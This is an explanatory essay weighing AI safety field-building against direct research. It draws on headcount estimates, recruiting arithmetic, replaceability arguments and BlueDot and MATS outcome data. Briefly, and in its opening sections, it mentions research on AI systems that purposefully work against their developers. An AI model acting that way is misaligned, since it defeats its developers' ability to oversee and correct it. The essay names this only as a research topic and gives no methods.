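# Field-building or direct research: where the next hour of AI safety effort does more good

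## What is the choice between field-building and direct research?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Technical researchers study how AI models work internally, test them for dangerous abilities, and look for ways to keep control of a system that might act against its developers. Others in the field work on laws, standards and institutions.

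Someone who wants to help make AI safe can do direct research, which is work on the safety problems themselves, or field-building, which brings people into AI safety, trains them, or supplies what they need to work. Some funders call field-building capacity-building. Time spent on one usually comes out of time for the other, and people who worry about the same risks disagree about how to spend it. The main argument for field-building is that recruiting several researchers may lead to more research than the recruiter could do alone.

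### What field-builders do

The simplest example of field-building is an introductory course. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us* page, over 10,000 people have taken its free online courses. The organisation began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It now has 20 staff and also gives grants to people changing careers.

A mentored research fellowship takes fewer people and trains them in more depth. MATS, which Stanford students started as a part-time project, pays its fellows to do ten weeks of research, mostly in Berkeley or London, under mentors from AI companies and research groups. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, and by its own count about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

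80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide for people choosing careers, has a longer list. It includes student groups such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, shared offices such as Constellation and LISA where researchers from different organisations work side by side, and conferences such as the alignment workshops run by the research group FAR.AI. It also includes podcasts, grantmaking and career advice, which 80,000 Hours itself provides. Two Oxford students started the nonprofit in 2011, and it has put most of its effort into AI since early 2025.

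Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in AI safety, with roughly $400 million in grants in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants. Most of its funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and older documents use that name. When it changed its name, it split the work of a programme with "capacity building" in the title between two funds but kept the team together.

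Redwood Research, for example, is a nonprofit whose staff do direct research on what to do about AI systems that purposefully work against their developers. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, does both kinds of work. Its staff do research and also run a computing cluster and an introductory course.

Many people do both field-building and direct research, such as a professor who supervises doctoral students. Programmes can do both too. MATS exists to train people, but its fellows have also co-authored more than 160 papers. It seems best to classify each hour by the work done rather than by the employer, so a mentor's hour with a fellow is field-building, and the fellow's hour working on a paper is direct research. Field-builders often contrast field-building with "direct work", a wider category that includes policy jobs as well as research. A claim that field-building beats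 direct work may therefore rest partly on evidence about policy staff, and it may not apply to researchers.

### How many people work on AI safety

How much one more person can add depends on how many people already work in the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with around 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese's estimate for 2022 had been about 400, of whom 300 were technical.

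McAleese listed the organisations he could find, 70 technical and 49 non-technical. He looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of people working on safety at each. Curves fitted to the results gave growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. At those rates, the number of technical staff doubles in a little over three and a half years, and the number of non-technical staff in a little over two and a half.

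The two headcounts imply faster growth of 40% a year, from 400 people to 1,100 in three years. Some of that increase is not real, because the 2025 list includes existing organisations that the 2022 list missed. But the fitted curves probably understate growth, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. Google DeepMind, for instance, enters the data with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was founded. This inflates the early totals and makes later growth look slower than it was. For technical staff the disagreement is small (26% a year against 21%). Nearly all of it concerns non-technical staff, where the definition of the field is loosest.

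Readers objected that the count was too low. One pointed out that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and inferred that the current technical figure might be short by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from the new assumption about founding staff, which weakens the inference.

Better evidence of an undercount comes from the large AI companies. McAleese lists 105 safety and governance staff across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Olson (2026) also tried to count such people in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, the figure was about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, including some 200 at OpenAI. Replacing McAleese's 105 with that figure would raise the total from 1,100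 to nearly 1,400. The higher total is uncertain, though, because Olson complains of errors and of harm to users' mental health, so the column probably uses "safety" more broadly than McAleese does.

Training programme records also suggest a larger field. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the field still had 1,100 people, about nine in ten of them would have taken a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe. Either the field is much larger than that, or the alumni count used a broad definition of an AI safety job, or both.

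Papers have multiplied much faster than people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025 across a set of research venues, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers accepted there. The sharpest jump came between 2023 and 2024. Over those five years, the number of papers grew 38-fold, while the number of people would have roughly tripled at McAleese's growth rates. The most likely explanation is that many authors work outside the organisations on McAleese's lists, for example as academics who occasionally write a safety paper. A headcount of those organisations leaves them out, although they are doing direct research.

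There are errors in the other direction too. The non-technical list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both study many questions about AI that are unrelated to catastrophe. The technical list also mixes field-building with direct research. It includes 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, who are mostly field-builders, while BlueDot and 80,000 Hours appear on neither list. So nobody can work out from these figures how many recruiters the field has for each researcher, a ratio that would help a great deal in deciding what the next person should do.

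No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to exist. Extending McAleese's growth rates by a year gives just under 1,400 people, and with some allowance for those he missed, around 2,000 is plausible. That is small beside the AI industry, and the field may be shrinking relative to it. One of McAleese's readers put the growth of capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful, at 30 to 40% a year. It is not obvious, though, that a couple of thousand people is too few. When another reader compared the total unfavourably with the number of people working on climate change, McAleese answered that about 3,000 researchers had worked on the Human Genome Project (a figure he got from ChatGPT), and that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

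### Why the question is about the next person

Suppose six volunteers at a soup kitchen cook and one serves. Full pots stand on the stove while the queue stretches out of the door. A seventh cook would make soup that nobody has time to serve, whereas a second server would get another 40 bowls to people that evening. Marginal effort is the next hour or person added when everyone else's time is already committed, and in this kitchen it does more good in serving. Serving doesn't matter more than cooking overall, since there would be nothing to serve if the cooks went home.

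Now suppose a new volunteer comes and serves those 40 bowls. If she had stayed home, one of the cooks would have left the stove and served 30 of them, and the soup already made would have lasted the evening. Her counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her. It comes to 10 bowls, because 30 of the people she served would have eaten anyway.

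AI safety needs both field-building and research. Recruiters would have little to offer newcomers if there were no researchers to learn from, and without recruitment the field would have stayed at or near the few dozen full-time people that 80,000 Hours gives for 2017. Knowing which activity has done more good in total would not tell anyone which to do next. Someone might believe that courses and fellowships made the field what it is and still advise the next graduate to do research, because fellowships already turn out more people than senior researchers can supervise. Someone else might think that research is the field's whole purpose and still advise the same graduate to run a fellowship, because good candidates are going untrained.

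This is also why an organisation's record can mislead someone deciding whether to join it. 80,000 Hours argues that even if BlueDot's courses made each of those nearly 1,000 alumni only about 10% more likely to join the field, the effect would equal nearly 100 careers, or around 14 for each of the seven staff it then had. The 10% is an assumption chosen to look modest, and no one measured it. But even if it were exactly right, 14 would be an average over several years, and an applicant needs to know what one more employee would add. BlueDot Impact plans to grow from 20 people to 50 within a year. The thirtieth employee may add very little if its courses already reach most of the people who would respond to them, but may add as much as the seventh did if hundreds of promising students leave each course with nobody to advise them. Similarly, in research, one influential paper from a laboratory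 is weak evidence that the next person to join will produce another.

Some advocates of field-building make their case in marginal terms. 80,000 Hours quotes Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who thinks that many of the "marginal hires at larger organizations" in technical or policy work could found or join young field-building organisations, and would have more impact if they did. This claim only concerns people whose employers could spare them fairly easily, so one can accept it and still want the strongest researchers to stay where they are. Neither source is neutral, since Bergal's employer funds field-building and 80,000 Hours does it, but both see a lot of hiring that outsiders do not.

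The better choice can change as the field grows, so advice about either activity that was sound in 2017 could be wrong today. When only a few dozen people worked on AI safety, one more researcher raised the total by two or three per cent. In a field of 1,100, one more adds less than a tenth of one per cent and is more likely to work on something a colleague has already tried. Recruiting also becomes more crowded as more courses and fellowships compete for the same students.

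It also differs from person to person, depending on what else each could have done. 80,000 Hours allows that for people with exceptional ability in direct work, doing that work may also be the best way to build the field, provided they take the teaching and mentoring seriously. A doctoral student who leads a weekly discussion group for beginners gives up a few hours of her own experiments. A senior researcher who takes on three fellows for ten weeks may give up most of a paper, and far fewer people could have written that paper than could have run the student's experiments.

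## When does recruiting a researcher beat doing the research oneself?

A researcher who spends a month persuading a friend to join the field loses a month of research. If the friend then does twenty years of research as good as hers, and would otherwise have done none, the field gains far more research than it loses. This is the multiplier argument, the claim that time spent recruiting yields more research than the same time spent on research. People disagree about how many potential recruits would do this much good research, and how many of them would have joined anyway.

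### Two versions of the argument

The older version comes from effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In *The haste consideration*, Wage (2012) asked readers how long they would need, if they did nothing else, to convince one person at least as good as they were at improving the world. He thought most people could do it in less than two years.

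He then described two worlds. In world 1, you do nothing altruistic for two years and then spend the rest of your life improving the world as much as you can. In world 2, you spend the two years recruiting and convince one such person, who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. You then permanently stop altruistic work, and your recruit carries on in your place.

World 2 goes at least as well as world 1 by definition, because Wage stipulates that the recruit does at least as much good as you would have done in world 1. Many people object, he writes, that in world 1 you might have gone on to convince ten others. If so, by the same stipulation, the recruit must do something at least as good as convincing ten others.

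Wage gives no data for the empirical claim that you can find and convince such a person in under two years. His answer to the objection also makes this harder, since a good recruiter now has to find someone who recruits as well as she does. Another assumption, often a doubtful one, is that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing.

The growth of AI safety provides a rough check on Wage's supposition that a full-time recruiter brings in one person every two years. McAleese's 2025 headcount implies that the field was growing by about 25% a year. At Wage's rate, half the people in the field would have to be full-time recruiters to produce that growth, which seems very unlikely. So either recruiters work much faster than Wage supposed, or most newcomers arrive without their help, but we can't tell which from growth figures.

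Wage concluded that recruiting is a very good use of time, and that time now is worth much more than time later. If two years of recruiting can replace everything you would have done afterwards, the next two years plausibly matter more than the rest of your life, and starting a career with several years of study has a major drawback.

Recruiting can beat doing research even if the recruit adds much less than Wage assumed. Someone with 40 working years left who spends two of them recruiting gives up two years of research and, on Wage's assumption, gets 38 back. The recruiter would still break even if the recruit added only a nineteenth of that because they were less able, left early, or were already half inclined to join.

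Bergal (2026) gives a newer, more modest version in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal supposes that you can spend a little time either on direct work or on getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of their life. Recruiting the friend would almost double your lifetime impact, falling short only by the direct work you would have done in that time. If each attempt took a month and a recruited friend would work for 30 years, you could fail with 359 such friends, succeed with one, and break even.

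Bergal calls this the "naive case" and says it depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easy it is to convince people as talented as you are. Most of her evidence concerns the second premise, and she says she has no rigorous method for comparing the value of the two kinds of work. When she joined Coefficient Giving in 2021, she split her time between grants for technical safety research and grants for capacity-building. She later moved to capacity-building full-time, partly because she thought that team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. She thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have since become much better. Her comparison is about where money did the most good, though, and may not hold for an hour of a researcher's time.

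### Counting researcher-years

Both versions assume one recruit who is as good as the recruiter and would certainly not have come otherwise. Real recruiting reaches many people and changes the plans of a few, so it helps to write the gain as a product:

researcher-years gained = people reached × rise in the chance that each joins × quality relative to the recruiter × years of work

The result is measured in years of the recruiter's own research, so she can compare it directly with the time she gave up. It is a counterfactual effect because the rise in a person's chance of joining is the difference between that chance with her effort and without it.

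Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher takes a year off to run a course for 50 students. The course raises each student's chance of becoming a safety researcher by 4 percentage points, so on average it produces two additional researchers. Each is 0.6 times as productive as she is and works for five years.

50 × 0.04 × 0.6 × 5 = 6 researcher-years

The researcher gave up one year of her own research and gained six researcher-years from extra recruits. Each extra recruit brings three researcher-years (0.6 × 5), so she would break even with one every three years, or a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in each student's chance of becoming a researcher.

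Halving any input halves the result, but some inputs could be further than others from their values in the example. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. The ranges are guesses.

| Input | Value in the example | Range | Researcher-years gained | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 50 | 30 to 80 | 3.6 to 9.6 | about 8 |
| Rise in the chance of joining | 4 points | 0.5 to 10 points | 0.75 to 15 | about 0.7 points |
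| Quality relative to the recruiter | 0.6 | 0.3 to 1 | 3 to 10 | 0.1 |
| Years of work | 5 | 2 to 10 | 2.4 to 12 | 10 months |

The rise in a student's chance of joining the field is the only input that takes the gain below one researcher-year, and it is also the hardest for a recruiter to observe. She knows how many students took her course, and after a few years she will know how good they are and whether they have stayed. If ten of the 50 become safety researchers but eight would have done so without her, she has gained six researcher-years. If all ten would have done so anyway, she has gained none. Her list of successful alumni is the same in both cases, which is why evidence on how much programmes change careers matters so much to the argument.

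The value of reaching many people depends on how much it raises each person's chance of becoming a researcher. A video with 200,000 viewers that raised each viewer's chance by a thousandth of a percentage point would produce two extra researchers. Few people who make videos will get that many viewers. Bergal reports that a small share of books, blogs and videos accounts for most of the influence, whereas courses and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good.

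Bergal's other premise concerns how good the recruits are compared with the recruiter. If the course in the example took a year from someone ten times as productive as the people she recruited, she would only break even. Someone whose own research is no better than theirs would gain ten years of research for one year of work. Two people can therefore agree about the course's effects and both be right to choose differently. The comparison should also use only the extra recruits, not the whole class. The keenest and ablest students might have joined anyway, in which case the two extra recruits will be weaker than the average graduate.

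Organising ability matters too, because a good researcher may run a poor course. Bergal asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, about her claim that many marginal hires would do more good in field-building. He did not know how many of them could found or shape a good organisation, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done, and found it "very unclear" which was better. But he also thought that any rule of thumb that would have discouraged people from working on MATS early on looks bad in hindsight. That is a notable concession from someone who chose to build a research organisation, but MATS is one of the most successful programmes in the field, so we can't infer much from it about the typical one.

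The formula leaves out some of the research time a programme uses. If three senior researchers, each twice as productive as the recruiter, give a month each to teaching on her course, the programme takes the equivalent of a year and a half of her research time, and the break-even rise goes from about 0.7 points to 1. The formula also treats a researcher-year as worth the same however large the field becomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has modelled the growth of social movements, doubts this in a 2017 foreword to *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015). He argues that a movement twice the size may have much less than twice the value, because larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and returns to work within an area diminish. He suggests that for some problems the ideal community includes as many as possible of the people best placed to contribute,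 and few others. A recruiter who accepts this should focus less on class size and more on selecting those people.

### Why the haste consideration lost support

Nine years after Wage's post, Carey wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that nobody in effective altruism seemed to believe the post's argument any more. He gave three reasons: growth levels off, recruits do not change their minds when the recruiter does, and the people who are easiest to recruit are recruited first.

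The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Wage's claim about haste is separable from his claim about recruiting, in a comment that Tomasik reproduces in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*. Ord thought it uncontroversial that growth could easily be the most important thing for a new movement to work on, just as Google's founders were right to spend some of their time hiring programmers instead of writing code. The case for haste, he thought, depends on how quickly the supply of interested people runs out. If only four people would ever be interested, one might convince all four early or later.

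Carey adds that a movement grows quickly until it has reached most of the people who are open to its ideas, and then slows down. Early recruiting then helps the movement reach its final size sooner but doesn't make it larger. Tomasik illustrates this with a quantity that grows 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46 and then stays at 50 for fifteen more periods. Starting the series one step further along, at 2, raises the total over all 23 periods by only 5.5%, from 884 to 933, although someone who saw only the first few periods would estimate the return at nearly 100% per period.

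Tomasik also tests the idea on the past. Suppose an activist movement had grown by 50% a year since 1975. Haste reasoning then implies that a year of one person's work in 1975 was worth 58 times as much as one in 1985, and almost 200,000 times as much as one in 2005. He finds this hard to believe, except perhaps for a rare founder such as Peter Singer, whose writing helped start the modern animal rights movement.

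This is a good argument against extreme haste but a weaker one against recruiting, because the 5.5% is a share of everything the movement ever does, and an individual needs to know how much her own contribution adds. In Tomasik's series, one extra unit at the start adds 49 units in the long run, because the series loses a 1 at the beginning and gains a 50 at the end.

Cotton-Barratt does the same calculation for people. He imagines a movement of 10,000 that gains ten members a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day. The movement therefore gains a day's work from 90,000 people, the difference between its present and final sizes. This is about 250 years of work, or 25 years for each extra recruit. If the movement will level off at 20,000 instead, each extra recruit adds only 2.5 years. He concludes that direct work is usually better once a movement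 is relatively mature, and that effects on growth are a key consideration while it is young.

One can apply this model to AI safety using McAleese's count of 1,100 people and his growth rates, which imply about 275 newcomers a year. In the model, one extra recruit now adds about 14 years of work if the field eventually levels off at 5,000 people, or a little over three if it levels off at 2,000. These are probably overestimates, because one more person does not bring forward every part of a field's growth. Cotton-Barratt warns of this in his own example, where he thinks the error is probably less than tenfold. He also assumes that a year of work is equally valuable whenever it happens, and notes that dropping this assumption would most likely favour direct work.

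Estimates differ on whether AI safety's growth has started to level off. Carey reports that effective altruism grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 but only about 10% a year in 2018 to 2020, and says he had seen similar patterns in AI safety. McAleese's later figures don't support this, since even his more cautious estimates show AI safety growing by more than 20% a year. Growth will presumably slow at some point, but nobody knows how large the field will be by then. Tomasik also allows that if AI with general human-level abilities arrives while a movement is still growing steeply, haste may be roughly the right policy after all, because the movement's size at that moment is what matters.

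### The easiest recruits come first

Carey argues that your best friends are much easier to recruit than your other friends, and that your friends' friends are easier to recruit than people one step further removed. This seems like common sense, and it weakens the multiplier argument more than the levelling-off of growth does. Recruiting also gets harder after university. In Carey's own experience, the people who did the most good with him or because of him were among his best friends from school and from a local group of readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He thinks his recruiting as a student had far more impact than his direct work at the time. His later recruiting made some difference, but less than his later direct work.

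In the formula, the rise in the chance of joining therefore gets smaller as the recruiter works through the people she can reach, so the average return overstates what another month of recruiting would yield. Suppose that, of the 50 students in the earlier example, whose average rise was 4 points, the first ten are her friends, with a rise of 18 points each, and the other 40 are strangers, with a rise of half a point each. If everyone takes the same amount of her time, the friends take about ten weeks and yield 5.4 researcher-years. The strangers take the rest of the year and yield 0.6, which is less than the research she could have done in those months. The full year of recruiting still yields six researcher-years for the one she put in, but she would have done more good by switching to research after the first ten weeks.

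Carey's advice fits this pattern. He has sometimes told university students not to spend too much time on recruiting, especially top students who might become distinguished academics or policymakers and may do better preparing for those careers. The best amount may be one month of full-time work for some and a year for others. He calls this a "very rough sense" and does not derive it from data. His advice is nearly the opposite of Wage's, which treated years of study as a drawback.

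If each person's first few weeks of recruiting are the most productive, a field might gain more by asking many researchers to recruit for a few weeks each than by asking a few to recruit all year. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, leans towards this view in a comment that Bergal includes in her post. He agrees with her that people do too little capacity-building, but emphasises that researchers should spend more of their own time on it.

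The objection applies less well to organisations. Strangers apply to MATS and BlueDot Impact, so these programmes don't depend on anyone's circle of friends, and an existing course can take another student with little extra time or money. They may run out of promising applicants or mentors, but at a much larger scale than one student talking to classmates. Carey's limit of a month to a year is therefore sensible for personal persuasion, but it is little help in deciding whether to take a job at a training programme.

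### When the recruiter changes her mind

Carey's last reason is that recruits may do what you want at first but not follow when your views change. He thinks this happened in effective altruism. Its leaders had told people they were joining an effort to answer a question, not adopting fixed beliefs. Members still became set in their habits, and when leaders shifted to what they now considered higher priorities, people complained that the movement no longer represented them.

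A commenter called AGB replied under Carey's post that this is a reason to recruit. Suppose that in 2015 you can work on cause P for a year or spend the year recruiting for effective altruism in general, which you expect to produce two years of work by people as able as you. By 2020 you have moved to cause Q, which you now think is ten times as valuable as P. Only 25% of your recruits have moved with you, so your recruiting has produced six months of work on Q. Those six months are worth five years on P, which makes recruiting five times as valuable as direct work, when you had expected it to be only twice as valuable.

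AGB ignored the recruits who stayed with P. If their work still counts at its old value, they add another year and a half, and recruiting comes out ahead by 6.5 to 1. If you leave them out, recruiting comes out ahead as long as more than 5% of recruits follow you to Q. The example assumes that the recruits do their work after you discover Q. Any work they finished before then went to P, as yours would have.

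Carey said the reply had changed his view a lot, and he added a note to his post conceding that this reason does not count against the haste consideration itself. He still did not accept that recruiting is a good response to uncertainty. He argued that people who join a movement because of one cause seldom switch to another, so the benefit from their future changes of mind is small, and those who switch may end up in conflict with those who do not. Recruiting also has a drawback that AGB had left out. People who spend their time persuading others harden their own opinions, and they lose time in which they might have thought of something better.

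That loss could be large even on AGB's numbers, where recruiting beats direct work by four years' worth of P. For each month that recruiting delays your own move to Q, you lose nine months' worth of P, so a delay of a little over five months would cancel the lead. It is hard to say how likely such a delay is. A full-time recruiter who repeats the same introductory arguments might well take that much longer to notice that the arguments are out of date, but one who spends the year arguing with able newcomers might notice sooner.

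In AI safety, a change of priorities will more often mean a new research topic than a new cause. Someone who has learned to run experiments on language models can use most of those skills on another topic, so more than a quarter of recruits might switch. The gain from switching is also probably less than tenfold. Neither AGB nor Carey gave a measurement of the share who would switch or the size of the gain.

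## How much of a recruit's work would have happened anyway?

Suppose a student takes an introductory course and later joins a research group, and the course organisers count her as a success. They could be wrong for two reasons. She might have joined the field without the course, or the research group might have hired someone just as good if she had never applied. People often confuse these possibilities, but they require different evidence. Comparing her with similar students who missed the course would help to show whether she would have joined anyway. Finding out whether the group could have hired someone just as good requires information about the other applicants, and her employer knows the most about them.

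Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done a person's work if that person hadn't. The formula for researcher-years gained leaves it out. In the formula's example, a researcher spent a year running a course and gained six researcher-years from two extra recruits. If each recruit beat an applicant who would have done the job 80% as well, and who then left the field, the gain falls to 1.2 researcher-years. If those applicants would have done the job 90% as well, the gain falls to 0.6.

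### How 80,000 Hours revised the argument

Replaceability was one of 80,000 Hours' founding ideas, and the organisation first applied it to harmful jobs. Its early post *The replaceability effect* assumed for the sake of argument that banking is bad and asked whether it is therefore bad to become a banker. If someone else would otherwise take the job, the bank does much the same harm whoever holds it, and a banker who gives away a large part of her salary adds donations that her replacement probably would not have made. MacAskill, one of the organisation's founders, took the subject into academic philosophy in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013).

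In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, his co-founder Benjamin Todd (2012) had already pointed out that when you take a job, the person who would have had it takes another, displacing someone there, who displaces someone else. The effect of your choice is the sum of the changes along the whole chain, whereas what Todd called the simple analysis compares you only with the first person displaced. If the chain ends with someone leaving the field, the field gains only a series of small improvements in who does what. If it ends at a job that would otherwise have stood empty, the field gains roughly one worker.

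Three years later, Todd published a correction and apology in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He described a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Her counterfactual effect is less than 100 lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. Todd still accepted this but thought people were moving from "less" to "almost nothing" without evidence. If her true effect is half of what it seems, she still saves 50 lives.

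Todd gave several reasons why the true effect of taking a job might be large. The employer may find nobody else at that salary, the top candidate is often much better than the next one, and the person who loses out is free to do good somewhere else. He admitted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and he worried that this had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. He did not estimate how replaceable people usually are. He thought this varied so much that a job-seeker should ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire her.

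### Researchers are replaceable too

Replaceability counts against direct research as well as recruiting. When the researcher in the example leaves for a year to run her course, her group can hire a substitute. If he does 80% of what she would have done, the field loses only 0.2 researcher-years. If her recruits are as replaceable as she is, they add 1.2 researcher-years rather than 6, so the return is still six to one.

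Recruiting has a lower return when recruits are easier to replace than the recruiter, which is probably common. Most recruits apply for junior jobs, and an experienced researcher may know things that nobody else available knows. If her substitute could do only half of her research, while the applicants her recruits beat could have done 90% of the recruits' work, she gives up 0.5 researcher-years by recruiting and gains 0.6. This is a much stronger reason for senior researchers to stay in research than for new graduates to do so.

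She may also be replaceable as a recruiter, since someone else might have run the course. An example from 80,000 Hours suggests this is less of a worry. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship. At the same time, it was trying to hire someone to help run the fellowship and heard from only a few qualified people.

### Is the best applicant much better than the next?

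A recruit who takes a job adds the difference between her work and the runner-up's, so replaceability matters less when that difference is large. 80,000 Hours argues that it is often large in AI safety. Some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer needs, and those few tend to get several offers. Employers may therefore struggle to fill a post, especially a senior one. Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, had a similar impression. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, he described important institutions that "ruthlessly compete" for a small pool of qualified people and said he is regularly asked for names.

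Some employers do not have a fixed number of places. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn points out that the trading firm Jane Street hires as many qualified people as it can find, so someone who accepts a job there does not take it from anyone else. An AI safety organisation that hired this way would gain one additional researcher from each good recruit, however many others had applied.

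Applicants have a different impression. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) complained that every role on the 80,000 Hours job board seems to attract hundreds of well-credentialed applicants, and that even strong candidates may not find work. He asked why organisations with plenty of money did not create more jobs if the problems were so urgent. He was writing about effective altruism generally, though much of the discussion turned to AI.

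Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied that applicants with great credentials often lack the particular skills and knowledge of the field that a role demands, and that many organisations do not have the management capacity to absorb more people. Nick thought any employer with 300 good applicants would pick the one who needs the least training. When technology companies were desperate for staff during the pandemic, he wrote, they hired people who were not a perfect fit and trained them. If the shortage is of managers, he would expect funders to spend more on producing them.

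Both impressions could be accurate, since a job can have 300 applicants and only one who is ready to do it. But Barnes's point about management supports much of Nick's argument. If an organisation can absorb only three new people a year, a fourth good candidate can join only by displacing one of them, and the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. A recruit who could manage other people might let the same organisation hire several more.

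The gap between the person hired and the runner-up also depends on how well employers can judge candidates. Ebenezer Dukakis, another participant in the discussion, asked how many of these organisations had checked that their selection methods predict good work. If the methods are poor, the person who came first may be little better than the person who came second, whatever the hiring manager believes. Neither side produced data on how runners-up later performed. It seems likely that junior research applicants are fairly replaceable but people who can lead a team are not. If so, a programme's value depends heavily on a few of its graduates.

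### What people in the field say influenced them

The largest body of evidence on whether recruits would have joined anyway comes from two similar surveys that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team ran in 2020 and 2023. Bergal describes them in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Each time, the team surveyed a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so, including employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team wanted to evaluate its own grants and judge the value of capacity-building.

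The survey asked people to list, in their own words, the four things that had most influenced their current career path. Answers included "my partner" and particular writers. Bergal gives detailed results for 2023, when 329 people answered. Of these, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that her team was then funding. University groups were named most often, by 82 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 (20%) and the Effective Altruism Global conferences with 38 (12%).

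These are high numbers for an open-ended question, and they make it hard to believe that programmes had no effect. But they show how many people in the field had been through a programme and valued it, whereas a recruiter needs to know how many of the people a programme reached joined the field because of it. If a university group's only members were students who had already decided to work on AI safety and joined for company, the group would change nobody's career, yet many of them might name it as an influence years later. The survey also missed nearly everyone who attended a group and then went into another field. The groups that those 82 respondents named would look very effective if 500 people had passed through them, but much less so if 20,000 had.

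Bergal warns that the sample was not representative. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building, and people who knew that Coefficient Giving was asking may have thought first of what it funds. Both would inflate the 60% figure. She says her team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but she does not give a corrected figure. The answers also mainly reflect what programmes did between 2020 and 2022.

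People may also sincerely call a programme important when little would have changed without it. Hazell told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had been very important to him, but also that he "probably would've eventually found" his way into AI governance regardless, and that the programmes had made him useful much faster. They gained the field perhaps a year or two of his work, so crediting them with his whole career is far too generous. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS, where he developed its agenda and found its first staff.

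Nobody knows how many of the 60% are like Hazell, and the survey is consistent with both a low and a high share. Funded programmes account for 12% of the people surveyed if one in five of the 60% would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and for 48% if four in five would have.

### BlueDot's record

BlueDot Impact has published something closer to a counterfactual estimate than 80,000 Hours' figure of nearly 100 extra careers. 80,000 Hours reached that figure by assuming a 10% effect on nearly 1,000 alumni, out of more than 7,000 people the courses had reached. It concedes in a footnote that the true calculation is more complicated, since some alumni will leave, others will join later, and volunteers who led discussions deserve part of the credit.

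The alumni total is uncertain. BlueDot Impact says on a course page only that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact put the number of people working on this full-time at two to three thousand. The alumni total of nearly 1,000 is more believable against that figure than against McAleese's count of 1,100, but it would still be between a third and a half of the field.

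BlueDot Impact accepted 342 people from 450 applications to its 2022 alignment course. It judged from each participant's CV and application form that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, after an alumni survey and a search of online profiles, it counted 123 who worked on AI safety more or less full-time. The increase doesn't show that the course brought in all 105 newcomers, since some might have entered the field anyway.

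BlueDot divided the 105 people by what they had written in their applications. Of these, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them find better roles sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course, and uses 20 as its estimate of the people it added.

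Twenty people are 16% of the 123, so 80,000 Hours' figure of 10% is somewhat more cautious than BlueDot's own estimate. The twenty are also about 6% of everyone accepted, not far from the rise of 4 percentage points in the previous section's invented example, so if BlueDot is right, that example was not wildly optimistic.

BlueDot's estimate of 20 could be too high or too low. ChatGPT appeared between the start of the course and the follow-up, and drew many people's attention to AI. Some of the 20 might have moved into AI safety for that reason, and people who credit a course in a survey cannot easily tell. On the other hand, people often abandon tentative plans. If a fifth of the 85 would have done so without the course, BlueDot should add 17 people to its estimate. BlueDot is also evaluating its own course, although an organisation that wanted only to look good could have reported all 105.

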